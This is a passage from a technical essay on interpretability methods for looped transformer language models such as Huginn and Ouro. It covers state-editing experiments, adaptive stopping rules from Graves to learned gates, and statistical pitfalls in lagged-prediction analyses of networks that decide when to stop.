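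In Huginn, by contrast, edits worked only within about two passes of the point for which Wang and Reid had computed the lens. Editing the last such window was exactly as effective as editing the last three, while editing only the second-to-last succeeded in 3 per cent of trials. The overall success rate was low, at 13 per cent, partly because Huginn answered only 44 per cent of the unedited questions correctly.

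Wang and Reid altered the injected input to find out what keeps a concept present. Reducing it to a quarter of its strength during only the last four of sixteen passes changed the next word in all eight prompts. They also replaced it with the injected input of a prompt that differed in one word. In all 30 tests, the answer changed to that of the new prompt, even when the replacement began at the twelfth pass, and the old answer faded within about two passes. This matches the linear equation's prediction that changes to h fade and changes to e last.

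The replacement experiment shows that Huginn keeps recomputing an intermediate concept from the injected input. In recordings, the concept appears by the second or third pass and stays readable through the sixteenth, so it looks as though each pass receives it from the one before. A lagged analysis that left out the injected input would attribute that input's influence to the earlier states.

### How far a change travels in one pass

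Some edits do last. *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?* (Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues, 2026) studies a small model that applies a four-layer block six times. The model had learned facts that each link one entity to another. Each question gave a starting entity and ten relations to follow, and training had rewarded only the final entity.

Massoli and colleagues trained probes to read the intermediate entities, then edited the last one in the chain that the model had clearly reached. They replaced only the part of the state that identifies the entity:

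h′ = h + P·(h_donor − h)

The donor state h_donor came from a question with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations, and P keeps only the directions that the probes use. Since the researchers knew all the facts, they could work out which entities should follow if the model continued from the donor's entity.

After edits in the second to fourth passes, they read the entities one pass later. The next two entities in the chain matched the donor's in 81 to 98 per cent of cases, the third in 31 to 71 per cent and the fourth hardly ever. Edits in the second to fifth passes redirected the final answer in 79 to 97 per cent of cases, at least 67 percentage points more often than equally large edits in random directions. Edits in the first pass also redirected most answers, but edits in random directions did so there in 51 per cent of cases, so that result is much less specific.

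Another control used donors that had reached the same entity through other relations. These edits did not change the original answer in more than 99.5 per cent of cases. The model's next steps therefore depend on the entity and hardly at all on how the model reached it.

Recording this chain only once per pass would make direct and relayed influences appear at the same lag, because one entity influences the next two or three before the next value is recorded. The decision network had the same problem, because its signals could cross several units between recorded values. Recording after every layer would help separate the steps.

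The number of steps a model takes per pass also depends on its training. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained looped models to follow links around a cycle of 16 nodes that the prompt lists in random order. On eight-link questions, a model with sixteen passes advanced about one link per pass in two of the three training runs examined. A model with only four passes, each through a larger block, followed several links per pass.

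They then copied states into an eight-pass model from a donor question with the same cycle but a different starting node. On questions with six links, two of three training runs with the same architecture and training procedure always gave the donor's answer if the copy came after the second pass or later. The third did so only from the sixth pass. When the donor had the same starting node but a different cycle, only one of five runs combined the two walks as expected, so the copied state usually held more than the current node.

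Massoli and colleagues found a related effect in models that recall single facts. When the training loss applied only to the last pass, the facts became readable gradually. When the loss applied to every pass and each pass had its own readout, the facts were almost fully readable after the first pass. A lag that suits a Granger test on one trained model may therefore not suit another, even if both have the same architecture.

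### Moving states between passes

An experimenter can also move a state to a different pass of the same model. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) did this in *Beyond the Training Horizon* with two small looped designs that follow chains of relations. One injects the input at every pass and keeps the current entity at a fixed position. The other receives the input only once and moves the current entity from one relation to the next along the text.

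In the second design, they copied the state of an early entity to a later position and checked whether the model applied the next relation to it. With a newly computed state, the score for the correct next entity was 0.650. With a state of the same entity from a later pass, the score was 0.038, although the entity was still readable in 96.9 per cent of cases. Adding the average difference between new and old states to an old one raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting it from a new one lowered the score to 0.031.

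The first design has a similar marker for relations. Replacing a relation's state with its state from two passes later made the model skip that relation, and the share of correct steps fell from 93.8 to 9.4 per cent. Adding the average difference restored the share to 93.8 per cent, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

A state therefore encodes both its content and whether that content is still due to be used. If a patch from another pass has no effect, the content may be irrelevant or the donor state may be too old. Taking the donor state from the same pass or correcting for the average difference between passes avoids this problem. The finding may also explain why the edits of Massoli and colleagues lasted. Earlier entities remained readable in that model, but the model may no longer have been able to restart the chain from them.

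Neither design recovered reliably after an error, in contrast to the repairs in Ouro and Huginn. Input injection alone cannot explain the difference, because both Huginn and the first design use it. The first design's input contains only the starting entity and the relations, and the current entity is stored only in the state. A model may therefore be able to repair an error only if it can recompute the lost content from its input in the remaining passes. No study has tested this directly.

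### One component, one effect per pass

Because a looped model reuses its weights, a single component acts once in every pass. A one-number model shows why its effects can differ:

h(r+1) = 0.5·h(r) + e

The connection has the same weight in every pass, so raising h by 1 always raises its next value by 0.5. The effect on the output depends on when h is raised. In a model with four passes, the same increase adds 0.125 to the output if it comes after the first pass and 0.5 if it comes after the third.

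Wang and Reid measured both kinds of effect with their average derivatives. For states at the same distance from their target, the derivatives were almost identical across Huginn's passes (cosine similarity 0.9991) and similar across Ouro's (0.885). For effects on Ouro's final output, the derivatives for the same layer on different passes were no more alike (0.676) than those for layers picked without regard to their weights (0.711). Derivatives for different prompts partly cancel over long distances when averaged, so a small average does not rule out a large effect on a particular prompt.

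A looped model runs the same heads in every pass, so each edge in its wiring diagram needs a pass number at both ends. An experimenter can test whether head 3 in the second pass influences head 7 in the third, but "head 3 influences head 7" doesn't specify which passes to test. For each such pair of heads, there are 6 ways to choose an earlier and a later pass in a four-pass model, and 120 in a sixteen-pass model. Deleting a head's weights removes it from every pass, while silencing it can be limited to one. In Ouro, these two interventions could easily lead to opposite conclusions about whether the head matters.

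A regression that pools all passes would average over these effects, so each pass needs its own regression while the states still change. Near a fixed point, the weights and states both repeat, so the effects from one pass to the next stay the same and a single graph would describe all later passes. Lagged prediction cannot recover that graph because the variation it needs has disappeared, but an intervention can because the experimenter introduces new variation.

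## Networks that decide when to stop

In most of the looped models described so far, the experimenter set the number of passes. In an adaptive network, a stopping rule sets it based on the internal states that an analyst wants to study. The length of each recording therefore depends on the activity in it, which affects lagged prediction and interventions differently.

### From adaptive computation time to learned gates

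Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network learn how many times to update its state before it moves on to the next input. For each input, the method works as follows:

1. The network updates its state and computes a candidate output.
2. An extra unit turns the new state into a stopping probability between 0 and 1.
3. The network adds this probability to a running total. If the total is below a threshold (0.99 in the experiments), it returns to the first step with the same input.
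4. Once the total reaches the threshold, the network stops. Each earlier step gets its stopping probability as a weight, and the last step gets whatever remains of 1.
5. The final output is the weighted average of the candidate outputs, and the state passed on to the next input is the weighted average of the states.

Suppose the stopping probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The running total goes from 0.1 to 0.4 to 1.1, so the network stops at step 3 and weights the three outputs 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the candidate outputs are 2, 4 and 5, the final output is 0.2 + 1.2 + 3.0 = 4.4.

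Training adds a penalty proportional to the number of steps plus the last weight, here 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. This sum can jump when the probabilities change slightly. With a third probability of 0.58, the total probability reaches only 0.98, so the network needs a fourth step. If it stops there, the last weight is 0.02 and the sum rises to 4.02. The output hardly changes, because the extra step has so little weight. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) illustrates the same discontinuity. Graves ignored the jumps during training by treating the number of steps as constant.

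The method helped a simple recurrent network tell whether a list of up to 64 ones and minus ones contained an odd number of ones. It cut the average error from almost 40 per cent to below 5 per cent, provided the penalty was small. *Universal Transformers* (2018) applied the method to each text position separately, so that finished positions stopped updating while the others continued. According to *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026), later versions of that design often left the method out.

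In *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) redefined each stopping probability as the chance of stopping at that step if the network has not stopped already. The same three numbers now give a 0.1 chance of stopping at step 1, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 at step 2 and 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.44 at step 3, which leaves 0.19 for later steps. The network samples its stopping step from these probabilities and returns only that step's output, so it can run for two steps on one occasion and four on another with the same input.

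Ouro computes the chances in the same way, but it adds them up and stops at the first pass where the sum reaches a threshold, rather than picking a pass at random (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*). In the example, the sums after the four passes are 0.10, 0.37, 0.81 and 1. A threshold of 0.3 stops the model after two passes, 0.5 after three and 0.9 after four. Training first adjusts the gate and the language model together, then freezes the language model and teaches the gate to continue only while another pass noticeably improves the prediction.

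A convergence rule needs no training. Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, compared the predicted probabilities after each pass with those from the previous pass and stopped processing a token once the difference fell below a threshold.

An analyst also has to distinguish between the number of passes a gate predicts and the number the network runs. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained gates by scoring a weighted blend of the states from all passes. In a model with 370 million parameters, the gate predicted an average of 3.74 passes, but tokens ran for an average of 7.76 of the 8 possible passes when the cumulative probability of stopping had to reach 90 per cent. If a token has an 18 per cent chance of stopping at the last pass, its cumulative probability reaches only 82 per cent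 before then, so it runs all 8 passes even if its predicted average is low. Any analysis by stopping time should therefore use the pass at which the token actually stopped.

### What learned gates responded to

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, published in July 2026, compared a learned gate with simpler ways of choosing when to stop. Its main experiments used a four-layer block that runs up to six times to evaluate arithmetic expressions modulo 23, with up to ten operations each. A second task was computing the parity of strings of up to 40 bits. It also tested the released 1.4- and 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro models without retraining them.

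The researchers compared two ways of training the small models. In joint training, the gate's probability of stopping at each pass determines the weight of that pass's prediction error. In fixed-weight training, the weights are the same for every input, and the model has no gate. After this training, the researchers used simple readouts to decide when to stop the model, such as the gap between the scores of its two most likely answers. The table gives the average number of passes needed to reach 95 per cent accuracy on the arithmetic task, over three training runs.

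| Training and stopping rule | Equal weight on all passes | More weight on early passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, same number of passes for all | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| Fixed weights, score gap | 2.19 | 1.38 |
| Joint training, linear gate | 4.49 | 2.80 |
| Joint training, two-layer gate | 4.30 | 3.58 |

The gates did respond to difficulty, giving later passes more probability when an expression had more operations. The problem was the states that joint training produced. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* froze a model trained with fixed weights and fitted a new gate to it, and this gate stopped early with almost no loss of accuracy. A new gate fitted to a frozen jointly trained model did no better than the original gate. One jointly trained model reached only 76 per cent accuracy even when it ran all six passes, compared with 100 per cent for a model trained with fixed weights.

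For an influence analysis, the gate matters both during training, when it shapes the connections between states, and afterwards, when it selects which states the model uses. Two networks with the same architecture but trained with different stopping rules may therefore have different internal influences, even if an experimenter later runs both for six passes.

The results for Ouro were more even. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the best simple readout was more accurate than Ouro's gate in five, used fewer passes in seven and did both in three. The comparison slightly favours the readouts because the researchers chose the best of several for each benchmark.

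Prediction uncertainty tracked difficulty much better than hidden-state movement did. In the arithmetic models trained with equal weights, the number of operations had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the uncertainty of the prediction, but only 0.35 with the distance the hidden state moved in each pass. A network that stops only when its hidden state stops moving may therefore keep running after its answer is settled.

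### When individual tokens settle

Logan measured convergence in a small looped model trained with eight passes on average. Predictions were still changing noticeably for 33 per cent of tokens at the seventh pass, 10 per cent at the eighth and 0.1 per cent at the sixteenth. Spaces settled earliest on average and content words latest. A rule that stops on convergence matched the quality of eight passes with an average of 4.94, whereas a gate trained to predict convergence needed 7.99. These results come from a single training run.

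Other measurements suggest that the order in which tokens settle is only weakly related to their order in the text. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of only 0.14 in Huginn between a token's position and the pass at which it converged. A later token can settle before an earlier one that it attends to. *FlashLoop* (2026) reports that most tokens still changing in a late pass were also changing in the pass before, so a settled token rarely starts changing again.

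The gate can also stop at a different pass from the one at which the answer settles. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) recorded the first pass after which a token's most likely prediction never changed. In six of eight looped models, this was the first pass for 76 to 89 per cent of generated tokens. In runs of six passes, Ouro's gate signalled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 passes after the prediction was final. The gate of another model, LoopUS, signalled a stop 16.6 passes after.

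Harder mathematics problems barely changed these patterns, whereas longer expressions did in the July study. The difference may come from the unit of measurement. The small arithmetic models produce one answer per expression, while a written solution to a hard problem is mostly ordinary words that are easy to predict.

Ouro's stopping times also vary little from token to token. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) used thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5 and found that most tokens stopped after the second or third pass and almost none after the first. A token usually stopped at the same pass as the one before it. In the versions tuned for reasoning, about 80 per cent of generated tokens stopped after the second pass at a threshold of 0.3. Mishra and colleagues attribute this uniformity to a training penalty that pushes each token separately towards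 the same distribution of stopping probabilities. Applying the penalty to the average over all tokens would allow individual tokens to differ. Ouro as released is therefore a poor model for testing how variable stopping affects an analysis.

### Late passes contain a selected sample

If a network stops processing each token once its prediction has settled, the recordings from late passes include only the tokens that took longest. With Logan's figures, about 100 of 1,000 tokens would remain at the eighth pass and one at the sixteenth. A graph for the eighth pass would mostly describe content words, and differences between an early graph and a late one could come from the change in tokens alone. The sample also shrinks, so a regression with 2,560 predictors would need to start with more than 2.5 million tokens to have enough left at the sixteenth pass.

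Selection can also create false links. Let units a and b each be 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of each other, and let the next value of a third unit c be a copy of b. Over all inputs, a does not help to predict c. Now suppose the stopping rule ends every run in which a and b are both 1. In the remaining runs, c is always 0 when a is 1, but it is 1 half the time when a is 0. If the analyst has not recorded b, a now explains a quarter of the variance in c, which gives a Granger value of

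F(a→c) = −ln(1 − 0.25) = 0.29

Recording b removes the false link, because b predicts c exactly. More generally, a stopping rule that depends only on states already reached does not bias a regression that includes all those states and has the correct functional form. But in a deterministic network, such a regression predicts perfectly, which leaves no errors for a Granger test to compare. A usable regression therefore has to leave out some units or approximate their effects, and selection by the stopping rule can then distort the results.

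The simplest solution is to keep running and recording tokens after they would have stopped. Logan's test program did this, and so does Ouro's released code, which computes all four passes regardless of the gate's output. The recordings are complete, but the network may behave differently when tokens really stop. In a transformer, later tokens read the keys and values of earlier tokens at each pass, and a stopped token produces no new keys or values.

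How the network handles a stopped token's missing keys and values affects its predictions. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, hiding them made predictions 0.035 bits per byte of text worse than those of a model without a gate that ran for the same number of passes. Reusing the token's last keys and values made predictions 0.020 bits better. An analyst studying the network that stops should therefore record it while it handles missing keys and values the way it normally does.

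PonderNet's random stopping allows another correction, borrowed from survey statistics. If an input that continued past the second step had a 63 per cent chance of doing so, as in the example with 0.1 and 0.3, the analyst can count it 1/0.63 ≈ 1.6 times to stand in for similar inputs that stopped. This works only if every kind of input has a real chance of continuing. In an experiment on binary addition, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that PonderNet's training often led to nearly deterministic stopping, which would make the correction useless.

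### Copied states add rows but no variation

Many adaptive networks copy a stopped token's state forward so that other tokens can still attend to it. *Sparse Universal Transformer* (2023) copies a token's state from the previous layer once its stopping probabilities sum to more than 0.999. Mishra and colleagues' method for Ouro lets later tokens use the last keys and values computed for a stopped token.

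Consider a token that stops after the third of eight passes, with these values in one unit:

0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6

The recording contains seven transitions between passes, but the network computed only two of them. The other five just copy the previous value, so the unit's own past predicts its next value perfectly. A significance test that counts seven observations would overstate the evidence.

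Copies also weaken real links. Suppose that while a token is running, each pass changes the receiver by the source's value plus noise of equal variance, so that the Granger value is ln 2, or 0.69. After the token stops, both source and receiver stay fixed. If the running steps make up a share π of all recorded steps, and stopping is unrelated to the source's value, one linear regression over all of them gives

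F = −ln(1 − π/2)

When two of seven steps are real, F falls to 0.15 although the connection has not changed, so a network that stops earlier would appear to have weaker connections.

Removing the copied steps restores the value of 0.69 in this example, but in a real network the remaining sample is again selected. The analyst should also remove stopped tokens only as receivers, because running tokens continue to read them, so they can still act as sources. A stopped token's value is constant across passes but differs between inputs, so a separate regression for each pass, fitted across inputs, can still detect its influence.

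Neighbouring tokens in Ouro usually stop at the same pass, so their copied states would all become constant at once. In a test that pools passes, this shared change could look like influence between the tokens, much as the external signal in the decision network may have created false links.

### Two routes from an intervention to the answer

Changing a state can alter the answer directly, and also indirectly by making the network stop earlier or later. These two effects can have opposite signs.

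Suppose a state grows by 2 at every pass and the network stops once the state reaches 7. A normal run goes through 2, 4, 6 and 8, then stops after four passes with an output of 8. If an experimenter adds 1 to the state after the first pass, the run goes through 3, 5 and 7, then stops after three passes with an output of 7, which is 1 lower than before. With the number of passes held at four, the edited run would have reached 9, so the direct effect of the edit is +1 and the effect of stopping early is −2.

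In general, let Y(edit, n) be the output with the edit after n passes, and Y(none, n) the output without it. If the normal run stops after N₀ passes and the edited run after N₁, then

total effect = Y(edit, N₁) − Y(none, N₀)

direct effect = Y(edit, N₀) − Y(none, N₀)

effect through the number of passes = Y(edit, N₁) − Y(edit, N₀)

The last two add up to the total. Y(edit, N₀) is the output with the edit applied but with the number of passes that would have occurred without it. An experimenter can measure it by switching off the stopping rule and reading the output after N₀ passes. The July study of learned gates read its models' answers this way after every pass, but did not edit their states. The concept-swap experiments in Ouro described earlier let the model run all four passes, so they measured direct effects and did not test how the edits would work with the gate switched on.

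The split between the direct effect and the effect of stopping early can depend on the number of passes the experimenter holds fixed. Suppose the state doubles at every pass and the threshold is still 7. A normal run goes through 1, 2, 4 and 8, and adding 1 after the first pass changes this to 2, 4 and 8. Both runs end at 8, so the total effect is zero, and someone who compared only the final answers would conclude that the state does not matter. With four passes, the direct effect is 16 − 8 = 8 and the effect of stopping early is −8. With three passes, the direct effect is 8 − 4 = 4 and the effect of stopping early is −4. Researchers reporting results from a nonlinear network should therefore state the number of passes they held fixed, and preferably give both versions.

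With Graves's method, isolating the direct effect of an edit requires holding fixed both the number of steps and the weights on the candidate outputs. If an edit raises the second stopping probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the network still stops at step 3, but the weights become 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. With the same candidate outputs of 2, 4 and 5, the result falls from 4.4 to 4.1.

In a language model, the experimenter has to fix the stopping pass of every token, not just the edited one. If an edit makes one token stop after the second pass instead of the third, a later token in its third pass reads older keys and values from that token, and may then stop at a different time too. None of the studies discussed here has split an edit's effect in this way in a language model.

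### Aligning activity to the stopping point

Researchers can align recordings from an adaptive network by the number of passes since the input arrived or by the number of passes before the network stopped. Asadpour and Wong-Lin found many more links when they aligned trials to the decision, and aligning a looped model's recordings to its stopping point could help in the same way.

In the closest test on deep networks, *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to combine a list of permutations and report the running result at every position. For each position, they found the first pass after which the answer no longer changed. Correct answers spread along the list at a steady speed, which was one position per pass in models trained with as many passes as positions and two in models trained with half as many passes.

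Measurements that ignored this finishing point were uninformative. In a separate set of 50 models trained on simpler tasks, skipping a single pass never damaged a solved example, whether or not the model could handle longer lists. When Zhang and colleagues sorted skips by their distance from the finishing point, skips were completely harmless only after the computation had finished. They also replaced the state at one position and ran the remaining passes. The change damaged later positions in the list only if those positions were unfinished. The same edit at the same pass can therefore have a large effect or none, depending on how far the computation has progressed.

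These results support alignment for interventions, but the networks ran for a preset number of passes. Zhang and colleagues did not test lagged prediction, and they left Ouro and Huginn for later work. No published study appears to have aligned a Granger analysis of a deep network to a learned stopping point.

Such an analysis would have its own statistical problem, because it selects runs by what happens next. Suppose the next value of y is x + z, where x and z are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the run stops once y is at least 1. Over all runs, raising x from 0 to 1 raises the average of y from 0.5 to 1.5. Among the runs that stop at this step, the average rises only from 1 to 1.5. If z is unrecorded, aligning runs to the stop makes the effect look half as large as it is. The 2024 analysis aligned trials to a decision threshold, which could have distorted its links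 in the same way.

An intervention avoids this bias if the experimenter takes the stopping point from the normal run and places the edit relative to it, for example two passes earlier. In Ouro, the pass where the prediction becomes final may be a better reference than the gate, since much of what triggers the gate happens after the prediction is fixed. But a token that stops after two or three passes provides only one or two steps to align, so a model that runs longer, such as Huginn with a convergence rule, would be more informative to start with.
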